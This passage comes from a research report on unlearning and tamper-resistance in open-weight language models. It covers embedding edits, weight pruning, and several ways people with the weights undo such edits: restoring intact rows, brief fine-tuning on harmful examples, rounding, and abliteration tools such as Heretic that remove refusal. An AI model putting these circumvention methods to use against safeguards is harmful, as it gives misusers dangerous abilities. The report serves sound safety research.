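In some of their mistakes, the edited models answered as if the edited word were missing from the question, which suggests that they could no longer read it. After the full method removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model was asked who Hermione is and replied that "Who is" is a very general question. After CRISP and EMBER removed Halloween, Gemma was asked to explain the concept of a ghost and explained the word "a".

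A model can fail to recognise "Hermione" and still have facts about her in its layers. One way to test for this is to ask about her without using the edited tokens. An attacker who can only enter text could describe the character or get her name split into different tokens. *The Tokens Remember* finds that unusual splits can bypass unlearning in general, although the model may also fail to recall the fact if the split is too far from the usual one.

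Making words unreadable to the model also impairs its answers to harmless requests. After the full method removed Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it defined romance as a musical style and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Incoherent answers were most common for words that rarely appear outside the removed topic. Methods that edit only the layers showed the same pattern, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

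Suslik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. EMBER edits English tokens, so it would not suppress a topic when someone asks about it in another language. It may also work poorly for narrow or rare topics, because embeddings might barely represent them.

A more serious limit for open-weight models is that EMBER doesn't edit the output rows. In early experiments, even small changes to those rows severely degraded the text. Gemma 2 has tied embeddings (one table for both input and output), so the edited model needs an intact copy of the table for output. Anyone who downloads the model can undo the edit by copying the intact table over the edited one, without any training or data. Ordinary retraining showed no sign of recovering the topic through the intact table, but someone who knew how EMBER works wouldn't need to retrain. EMBER therefore adds very little protection to a tied model against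 someone who has the weights.

### Resetting rows and transplanting new ones

Proud and Fram tested what happens when someone puts the rows back. They used a four-layer research model with 67 million weights, designed by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, and trained their own copy on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then reset 140 rows for the names of people, places or things, which covered 27 facts. The model's recall on test questions fell to 0.06.

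To restore it, they took the rows for the same 140 tokens from a second model, the donor. Two models trained separately use different coordinates for their embeddings, so a donor row makes no sense in another model until someone translates it. Proud and Fram worked out the translation from 41,992 tokens whose rows they hadn't reset, by finding the matrix M that best converts the donor's rows into the edited model's. They then applied it to each missing row:

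new row = (donor row − average donor row) × M + average row in the edited model

Recall rose to 0.82 with Goodfire's released model as the donor, and to 0.77 with another copy trained on the Pile in a different random order. A stricter translation, which could only rotate and rescale the donor's rows, reached 0.41 and 0.29 with the same donors.

A control experiment shows that a high score with donor rows does not prove that a model's layers already held the facts. Proud and Fram tested another model, whose training data they had filtered to leave out the people and places in the 27 facts. It scored 0.03 before they gave it donor rows and 0.60 afterwards. Its layers had never been trained on these names, so the donor rows must have supplied much of the knowledge.

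The edited model recovered more than the filtered one. The difference of about 0.2 could be knowledge that survived in the edited model's layers, or layers trained with these names could be better at using embedding rows for them, wherever those rows come from. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how the original facts were divided between rows and layers.

The control also shows that embeddings can carry facts into a model that lacks them, which fits Barenholtz's results with word vectors. The model had tied embeddings, so a transplanted row affected both its input and its output. If the rows for a country and its capital point in related directions, inserting both may be enough to make the model produce one when given the other.

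The transplant attack needs a donor that knows the facts, and anyone with such a model could just ask it. The attack would be more useful to someone who has a weak donor and wants the knowledge in a stronger model. An attacker might also use the edited model's own output rows as the donor. Suslik and colleagues regard untied models as safe from simple copying, since their input and output tables differ. But EMBER leaves the output rows intact, and a translation between the tables, fitted on all the other tokens, might recover part of what EMBER removed from the input rows, though how well is unknown.

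Resetting whole rows is impractical for removing knowledge from most current models, because it needs tokens that stand for only one thing. Proud and Fram checked 307 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary and only one qualified. The rest of the names share their pieces with unrelated words, so resetting a piece would damage those words too. EMBER avoids some of this problem by subtracting only part of a row. It can edit "demort", a fragment of "Voldemort", almost without affecting anything else, and leave most of the row for "Harry" in place.

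### Models with larger lookup tables

Some newer models keep much more of their knowledge in tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek. At certain layers, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up extra rows in a very large table, and its current hidden state determines how much weight the result gets. The phrase "Princess of Wales" can then have its own rows, so the early layers don't have to build its meaning from separate tokens. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both use such tables.

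When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained model, it kept 29 to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. Factual knowledge apparently depends on these tables much more than reading comprehension does, which makes the tables a more promising target than ordinary embeddings. The results may exaggerate the difference, since the model had never been trained to work without its tables. The facts it could still recall must have come from elsewhere in the model.

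Cai and colleagues changed individual facts by editing only the table rows. A simple version, which fine-tuned the rows selected by the fact's subject, succeeded on 99.0% of the edited questions but only 59.1% of reworded ones, because different wording selects different rows. Their own method generates several wordings of each fact, finds one set of changes that works for all of them, and limits how much it changes rows that many other texts use. It succeeded on 97.0% of the reworded questions.

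That experiment replaced one answer with another, which is easier than erasing the first. It left the rest of the model unchanged, so any information stored there about the old answer remains. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also changed an answer without erasing the original. Its models have a separate embedding row for each token in many of their layers. Given the text "Country: Spain" but with Germany's rows swapped in, a model wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. The information about Madrid was still in the model, and restoring Spain's rows would have made it name Madrid again.

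## Whether a harmful ability sits in a separable set of weights

Most of a model's abilities depend on its layers, which editing the embeddings doesn't change. A developer could instead look for the layer weights that a harmful ability uses and set them to zero. This works only if the harmful ability depends on weights that harmless abilities don't need.

A harmful ability can involve a disposition, knowledge and skill, which a model may not store in the same way. To write working malware, for example, a model must be disposed to comply with the request instead of refusing. It also needs knowledge, such as which programs have which flaws, and programming skill, which it mostly uses for harmless purposes. If an edit removes only the disposition, the knowledge and skill remain available to anyone who can restore the disposition.

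### Scoring a weight

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, developed a way to find the weights that harmful answers depend on. They disabled a model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. For a request x and an answer y, the loss is L = −log p(y | x), which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. The score of a weight W is the weight times its gradient, averaged over 412 requests:

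I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as W increases. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I(W).

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer about 11% more likely. A method that used only the size of the score would treat these two cases alike and could delete weights that make harmful answers less likely. Orgad and colleagues did the reverse to disable refusals, zeroing the weights with the most positive scores.

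They then computed the same score on 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. Here they ignored the sign, because a weight that strongly affects harmless answers in either direction is worth keeping. They zeroed a weight only if it ranked near the top for harmful answers and not near the top for harmless ones. Three invented weights show how this works (real scores are far smaller):

| Weight | Gradient on harmful answers | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on harmless answers | Decision |
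|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.001 | Zero it |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.001 | Keep it, since it works against harmful answers |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.09 | Keep it, since harmless answers need it |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the candidates for deletion were the top 0.004% of weights, and the protected weights were the top 0.07%. Removing the protected weights from the candidates left about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's weights to be zeroed, which is at most 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion.

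The score estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place. It can't exactly predict the effect of removing thousands together, so the evidence has to come from testing the pruned models.

### Harmful answers after pruning

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with harmful requests from collections that were not used in the scoring. A classifier rated each response from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and fully compliant answer). The table shows average ratings before and after pruning.

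| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning helped in every case in the table, though by very different amounts. With 16 invented examples in the prompt instead of 256, the pruned Llama model was no safer than the original (0.245 against 0.218).

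A harder test disabled refusals and made the model continue from the opening words of a compliant answer. Llama's rating fell from about 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B Qwen model scored 0.13, but the 32B model still scored 0.46. Some of the protection against milder attacks must therefore come from extra refusals, which an attacker can remove. But when the pruned models couldn't refuse, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

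Orgad and colleagues ran two controls to check that the choice of weights mattered. Zeroing the same number of random weights, of similar size and in the same parts of the model, changed almost nothing. Zeroing the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less than zeroing the top-ranked ones did, especially under the hardest attack.

Deleting weights chosen using only one type of harm also reduced other types. For example, deleting weights found from malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that combined malware with the harm being tested. The weights chosen for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those chosen for trivia questions. Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different knowledge, but models learn to refuse both, so the shared weights probably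 have more to do with answering forbidden requests than with the content of the answers.

### Why safety training seems to matter

The separation appeared mainly in safety-trained models. Orgad and colleagues tried many pruning strengths and recorded the largest drop in harmful answers among those that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 5 percentage points. When the attack supplied the opening of the answer, the drop was 92% for the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B but only 48% for the pretrained version. The drop was about as large in the pretrained Qwen models as in the safety-trained ones, but the pretrained models already refused or added warnings to 40 to 48% of harmful requests, so their pretraining data probably included examples of refusal.

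OLMo 3 7B is an open research model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training, so pruning could be tested at different stages. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to 10 points allowed on trivia, pruning cut harmful answers by 39% in the version trained to imitate good answers, and by 94% in the version from the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. In the same test, pruning cut harmful answers by 40% in Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training.

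Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights. They acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of further training in general without a controlled experiment. The results also varied with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, they found no useful separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with significant drawbacks at 7 billion, and the best separation at 14 and 32 billion.

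If this account is right, the method depends on the model having learned to treat harmful requests as a category, so a developer couldn't expect the same result from applying it straight after pretraining.

### The cost to harmless requests

Scores on most standard tests of general ability changed little after pruning. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen model. Scores fell most on instruction following, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

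Standard tests, such as those of trivia and mathematics, contain few questions that resemble forbidden ones, so they would miss damage to a model's answers to harmless questions that do. Orgad and colleagues therefore also wrote harmless questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered about 90% of them at length, but 73% of the 14B model's replies and 46% of the 32B model's now contained an apology.

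### What the pruned models could still do

To find out whether pruning had removed the models' understanding of harm, Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models to say whether a request was harmful and, separately, to explain why. Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The pruned models often refused even these questions, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the answers.

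| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of harmful answers | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

The models kept most of their understanding and lost nearly all their harmful answers, although Llama became much worse at recognising harmless requests. Without help starting their answers, Llama always refused to explain the harm and Qwen refused 99% of the time. These models would therefore be hard to use as content moderators that understand harm but can't produce it.

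Being able to explain why malware is dangerous doesn't prove that a model knows how to write it, so retraining gives better evidence of what the pruned models still know. Fine-tuning them on just 30 harmful requests and answers largely restored their harmful answers across all the tested categories, though some of the new answers had the form of harmful instructions without usable details. Thirty examples can't teach a model about malware, physical harm and privacy violations from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived. The small number of pruned weights also supports this conclusion. At 16 bits each, 80,000 weights hold at most 160 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel.

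So what pruning removed resembles a disposition more than a body of knowledge. It involves more than a choice between complying and refusing, because the models often broke down when they could no longer refuse. It is also less concentrated in particular layers than refusal is. Zeroing refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusals, but no comparably short run of layers reproduced the effect of pruning for harmful answers.

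Another experiment supports the idea that dispositions can be separable. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues identified weights involved in this spread and zeroed them before fine-tuning. The models learned the bad medical advice just as well but gave fewer malicious answers to other questions. Zeroing the weights for harmful answers didn't reliably have this effect, so giving harmful answers and spreading from narrow bad advice seem to depend on different weights.

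Pruning did not separate factual knowledge from harmful answers. In a control experiment, the researchers scored weights by how much they supported correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions, then pruned them in the same way. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method can't isolate every ability. However, factual recall in general is a very broad target, and a harmful answer needs facts too. The control didn't test whether a developer could remove one narrow subject, such as the properties of a particular pathogen.

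### Necessary weights and stored abilities

If zeroing some weights makes a model fail at a task, the model needed those weights for the task, but they don't necessarily store the ability. For example, deleting a token's output row stops the model from producing that token, but it doesn't change the earlier layers, which may still hold the ability.

Orgad and colleagues similarly describe the weights they identified as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since keeping only those weights and zeroing all the others leaves a model that doesn't work. If zeroing some weights has no effect, those weights may still store a fact that the model can also retrieve from elsewhere.

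*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) applies this to facts. It distinguishes the layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, from the parts that later extract it to form an answer. Methods that rank parts of a model by their effect on the output can select the extraction parts, but editing those may leave the fact in the model's internal activations, where an attacker could extract it another way. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup layers, which it locates by training simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations at each layer.

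A search's result also depends on how it defines importance. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, ran pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless requests through six Qwen and Llama models. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured how far this shifted the prediction of the next token. Copying activations in the feed-forward parts of the late layers had the most effect. Orgad and colleagues found a much wider spread, but they measured which weights are needed for a whole harmful answer, rather than where the difference between two requests affects the next token. Neither result shows where the knowledge in the answer is stored.

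### Searching for facts

Proud and Fram tested whether locating a fact first makes it easier to remove. Besides resetting embedding rows, they tried two forms of parameter decomposition, which splits each of a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the original. Ideally, each fact would need only a few pieces, which a developer could delete.

They first applied a method called VPD to Goodfire's small research model. They added a training objective that rewarded pieces whose removal would suppress one fact and spare everything else, and tried six settings on each of 34 facts. No setting worked, even on the facts used in training. Weak edits left the fact in place, while strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's performance on general text. The method sometimes picked exactly the same pieces for different facts, which can't happen if each fact has its own.

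Proud and Fram used another decomposition method, tPD, on facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the selected pieces was more specific than deleting random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in the other. But accuracy fell only from 90% to between 66 and 70% before other film facts suffered. RMU, which doesn't try to locate anything, removed about 70 percentage points. The comparison favours RMU, because they didn't check it for damage at that strength. They also didn't try to recover the facts after tPD. Their attack had restored less than half of what RMU removed, so they would have learned little if it had failed again.

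PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to a concept, then removes them from the weights. Proud and Fram tested it in Gemma 2 2B on two concepts, Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland. Retraining restored most of the comparison models edited with RMU, but none of those edited with PISCES reached the threshold for recovery. However, when Proud and Fram applied the same edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted recovery, even though the edit had removed less to begin with. The resistance may therefore come from the editing operation rather than from finding the right features. The random controls were incomplete and not fully matched for damage, so Proud and Fram call the result inconclusive.

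In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found vectors that encode concrete concepts in the weights of two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Some concepts can therefore be removed by editing specific weights. But their benchmark includes only concepts for which they had found such vectors, and a dangerous subject may not have any.

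### Facts planted in known weights

These failures could mean that facts have no separable location, or that they have one and current methods can't find it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) distinguished between the two explanations by choosing the location themselves.

The researchers worked with the feed-forward parts of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. These parts can be treated as a memory of many stored vectors, which the model adds together in proportions that depend on the input. The researchers first taught each model most of the facts about TOFU's invented authors. They then picked a random 10% of the stored vectors and trained the remaining facts into them, with all other weights frozen. They then tried to remove these remaining facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

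Lee and colleagues found that knowing the right location made no significant difference to how well the models forgot the chosen facts and kept the others, across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. They also compared three existing localization methods with a random choice of vectors, and in their main comparison the random choice did better on both measures.

When Lee and colleagues edited the wrong vectors, the vectors they had trained the facts into didn't change, so the model must have stopped giving the answers because other weights interfered. They didn't test whether the facts were easier to recover after one kind of edit than after the other, so location might still matter for how long an edit lasts.

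Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did test this in *LACUNA*. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. With 1 or 2%, the models couldn't memorise the details well enough. They then tried to remove the details of three of the groups.

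Existing unlearning methods almost completely failed to target the planted weights. In the smaller model, they changed a randomly chosen planted weight more than a randomly chosen other weight 50 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. An edit restricted to the planted weights, whose location was known, did so 91% of the time.

Next, they fine-tuned the edited models on the details of other invented people and asked about each removed person 200 times. The edit that used the known location leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO, which simply trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, limited leaks of phone and driving licence numbers equally well. SimNPO did more collateral damage, lowering the larger model's scores on two sets of science questions by 10 to 24 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the edit that used the known location.

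Knowing the location may therefore help a developer limit damage and make some facts harder to recover, even if it doesn't change how well the model appears to forget. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the edit with the known location also used a different training objective from the other edits. Boglioni and colleagues knew the location only because they had chosen it, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may not store a memory in any small set of weights.

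### A practised skill

There is less evidence about skills. The closest test is Proud and Fram's attempt to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B, though they edited whole layers rather than searching for particular weights. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model could solve declined slowly to 46%, then fell to 11% within six training steps, which left hardly any room to stop at a chosen level.

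Perl also proved hard to separate from Bash. In three of five runs that edited every layer, the damage to Bash exceeded the limit before Perl had fallen far enough. The same thing happened in all five new runs that added Bash to the material that training was supposed to preserve. Editing a single layer stayed within the limits every time, but a few training examples restored much of the Perl skill.

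Nobody in these experiments searched for weights specific to Perl, so such weights might exist. But languages like Perl and Bash share many operations, and a harmful skill may overlap even more with a harmless one. Writing malware, for example, uses ordinary programming skills. Orgad and colleagues designed their method to protect the weights that ordinary tasks need, and their pruned models kept most of their ability to write code, including most of the skill needed to write malware.

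## How edits to released weights are undone

Step 5 of the argument for deletion is that the removed ability stays missing whatever people do with the published file. Anyone who has the weights can reverse an edit in several ways, so how well the edit holds depends on how much effort the easiest one takes.

| What the weight holder does | What it takes | What it undoes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a copy from before the edit | The old file | Any edit made after a first release |
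| Puts the missing part back | A substitute for that part | Deleted or overwritten rows |
| Trains the model briefly | Some examples and a machine that can train the model | Many forms of unlearning |
| Removes refusal | A free program, for many models | Refusal training |
| Stores the weights with fewer bits | Ordinary conversion software | Edits made up of very small changes |

### A copy from before the edit

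A developer may discover a dangerous ability in a model after publishing it, edit the ability out and upload a new version, but people who downloaded the old version can keep using it. Their copies run without contacting the developer, often offline, so the developer can't correct them and usually doesn't know who has them.

Taking down a model's download page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Its users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 of the banned models then appeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

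Editing the model before its first release avoids this problem if the developer edits every version it publishes. Many developers release both a pretrained model and a version trained to answer questions. If they remove some knowledge only from the second, users can still download the pretrained model, which retains it.

### Putting a row back

Deleting a token removes very little of a model. In a model with about 8 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per row, the output row for " key" is about one two-millionth of the model. At 16 bits per number, the row takes up 8 kilobytes and the whole model about 16 gigabytes.

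After "The lock opens with a", the layers still produce the same final vector h, so the model only needs a row for " key" that gives a high logit with h. In the small example at the start, h was (2, −1, 1) and the row for " key" was (2, 0, 1), which gave a logit of 5. A different row, (2, −1, 0), also gives 2×2 + (−1)×(−1) + 1×0 = 5, so the probability of " key" returns to 66%.

A substitute row that works after one sentence may score too high or too low after others, so a good one needs more examples of the word in use. But training it changes only 4,096 numbers and leaves the other 8 billion alone, and the model doesn't have to learn anything about keys. Anyone with the original file can copy the row from it. Input rows can also be replaced, as the transplants from a donor model showed, although those rows carried some knowledge themselves.

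### Eight Perl programs

When an edit changes a model's layers, nothing is visibly missing, and the usual way to reverse it is further training. Proud and Fram used the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, because a computer can check whether a program works. Qwen3-8B made four attempts at each of 33 problems, and an attempt counted as a success only if the program passed its tests.

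One experiment used the unlearning method RMU to edit different numbers of layers in a language model. A run met the target if at least one of its saved checkpoints had lost at least 56% of the model's original success rate in Perl and stayed within set limits on damage to Python, Bash and general text. Editing a single layer met the target in all five runs, while editing more layers met it in at most two runs out of five.

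Proud and Fram then fine-tuned the five successful single-layer models on Perl. With eight examples, each model regained at least half of the performance it had lost. For example, a model that had dropped from solving 94% of the problems to 41% would again solve at least 67%.

A model can't learn a programming language from eight programs, so most of the skill must have survived the edit, which had changed only the feed-forward part of one of the model's 36 layers. Before the retraining, the models could still solve a fair number of Perl problems, so the result is less informative about an edit that removes a skill completely.

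### Pushing the edit further

A developer might therefore edit more layers or train for longer, but this risks a sudden collapse in the model's performance, as happened in the run that edited all 36 layers. In that run, the model succeeded in 124 of 132 attempts before the edit, 60 at training step 367 and 15 at step 373.

RepNoise, which pushes the model's representation of unwanted text towards random noise, acted more abruptly. In all eight runs, the loss of Perl performance jumped from 55–64% to 76–93% in a single training step. Later in those runs, the share of Bash problems solved had fallen by 20 to 25 percentage points, at least twice the drop Proud and Fram allowed.

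To stop training before the damage spreads, a developer needs a signal to watch. Testing finished programs is slow. The probability that the model assigns to correct Perl solutions is faster to measure, but it was a poor guide to how much Perl performance the model had lost. Another method, NPO, makes unwanted answers less likely than they are in an unedited reference model. At about the same fall in probability, models edited with NPO had lost 8 to 15% of their Perl performance, while models edited with RepNoise had lost more than three quarters.

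A model that produces nothing when asked for Perl after an edit may have lost the ability to start an answer while keeping much of the language in its weights, so the collapse doesn't prove that the edit deleted Perl. In early runs, models edited at several spread-out layers, or at all of them, went straight to cut-off or empty answers, while models edited at a single layer wrote programs that failed but were still recognisably Perl.

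Facts were easier to remove within the limits. When the target was a set of facts about film directors, every choice of layers gave a clean result in at least two of five runs. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who want to remove a body of facts, but skills like writing malware are probably harder to remove, as Perl was.

### Edits that disappear in rounding

Rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits for release can also undo an edit. The common 16-bit format, bf16, stores only two or three significant digits, which leaves gaps between the values it can represent. A change smaller than half a gap disappears when the file is saved.

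For a stored weight w and a change Δ that moves it away from zero, the saved weight is still w whenever

|Δ| < 2^(floor(log₂|w|) − 8)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Proud and Fram give the example of a weight of about 0.0123. Its base-2 logarithm is about −6.3, which rounds down to −7, so the threshold is 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003. The gap itself is twice that, about 0.00006. The nearest value that bf16 can represent is 0.012329, and two changes to it turn out as follows.

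| Change in training | Exact result | Saved in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.012339 | 0.012329, as before |
| 0.0001 | 0.012429 | 0.012451 |

Ten steps of training produce roughly the smaller change at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and roughly the larger one at 10⁻⁵.

A gentle edit can therefore shrink between training and release. In two early Perl runs with other unlearning methods, the probability of correct Perl solutions fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved 16-bit copies than in the original 32-bit models. Proud and Fram also changed the arithmetic used to run the models, so rounding the stored weights may not account for the whole difference. Either way, a developer who measures an edit during training and then publishes the 16-bit file has not tested the model people will download.

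Many users shrink a model further, to 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a smaller machine. This leaves much wider gaps between the values a weight can take. Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which this conversion brought back information that unlearning had suppressed. Users can reverse an edit this way without intending to or even knowing there was one.

The same rounding weakens recovery by light retraining. Proud and Fram retrained a Perl-edited model at 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples. With eight examples and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when they ran the retrained model in 16 bits, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 51 to 107%. In a similar check on Harry Potter facts in Gemma 2 2B, 90% was lost.

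This does not protect the model, because an attacker can train at a higher learning rate. At rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, almost all of the recovery survived the conversion wherever the attack had clearly worked in 32 bits. An attacker can also keep the weights in 32 bits, though the model then needs twice the memory.

The number of weight changes that survive rounding is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Proud and Fram rounded the weights of eight versions of a small Qwen model that had been fine-tuned to change its refusals. Rounding erased 37 to 41% of the intended weight changes, but the number of answers that complied with harmful requests rose or fell by at most eight out of 200.

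### Taking out refusal

If a developer has relied on refusal training, someone who wants to misuse the model only has to stop it from refusing. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Abliteration suppresses refusal by editing the weights so that the layers can no longer write along that direction.

Developers can train a model to withstand abliteration. Proud and Fram trained six versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film directors. Three received ordinary refusal training, and abliteration reduced their refusals to zero. For the other three, the training repeatedly removed the refusal direction, so the models learned to refuse without it. These models still refused 89 to 100% of the questions after abliteration. But someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model instead, and fine-tuning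 brought refusals down to 20% or less in all six models at the first measurement, after eight training steps.

Newer models aren't consistently harder to abliterate. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) used a free program called Heretic to remove refusal directions from recent open models and their predecessors. Afterwards, the newer Olmo model kept much more of its refusal than the older one, the newer Qwen and Gemma models kept somewhat more, and the newer Mistral Small kept no more. Each comparison rested on one run per model, so the smaller differences could be chance. Counting typical refusal phrases in the answers, the usual quick measure of success, agreed with an automatic judge on average but not for individual models.

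Abliteration has side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared the bets that models made on a market before and after the edit. Given identical evidence, the abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals did. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. Neither original had any skill at this task, so the experiment shows a change in disposition rather than a loss of skill. That change would matter to someone who relies on the model's judgement, but hardly to someone who wants forbidden instructions.

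### Twenty-one models, nine attacks

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers test their defences with different attacks and measures. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples. Others used harmless data, to test whether fine-tuning could erode the model's safeguards by accident. One left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

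Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so they also tested each model's general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam across many subjects. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original exam score. When they dropped this condition and looked only for the most harmful answers, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%, which would leave the model of little use.

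They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result that met the condition. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack on each. For 14 of the models, that attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak technique. It averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained a small add-on. Larger models were also vulnerable in early tests, where 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

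Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with defences against misuse or tampering built in during training. Two of them did a little better than the undefended version. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, lowered the worst harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, its exam score was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless material apart, left the exam score intact. It reduced the harm score after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average harm score under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

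Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves on three models. Four left the average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models trained to answer questions. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9% and still didn't keep the harm below 0.70. The seventh, TAR, gave a small improvement on one model and none on the other two.

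The defences did better against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, and it cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. No defence in this comparison kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version of the same attack. A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model and screens its customers' data might be able to impose these limits, but anyone who has the weights can choose the data and the number of steps.

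All these defences try to preserve refusal while leaving the harmful ability in the model. Hossain and colleagues didn't test models that someone had tried to strip of the ability, so their results are better evidence about suppression than about erasure. The results also show how much it matters to search for effective attack settings. A developer who tries an attack once, with one learning rate, could easily conclude that an edit holds when another of the 40 settings would have undone it.

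### Ready-made versions

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

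These counts rely on labels, so they miss unlabelled modified models. They may also include several versions of the same model, and they don't show how many people use the models or for what. NPR mentions a supporter of Islamic State who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, but also security researchers and police who might use such models to simulate attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, sees the models as tools like a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable.

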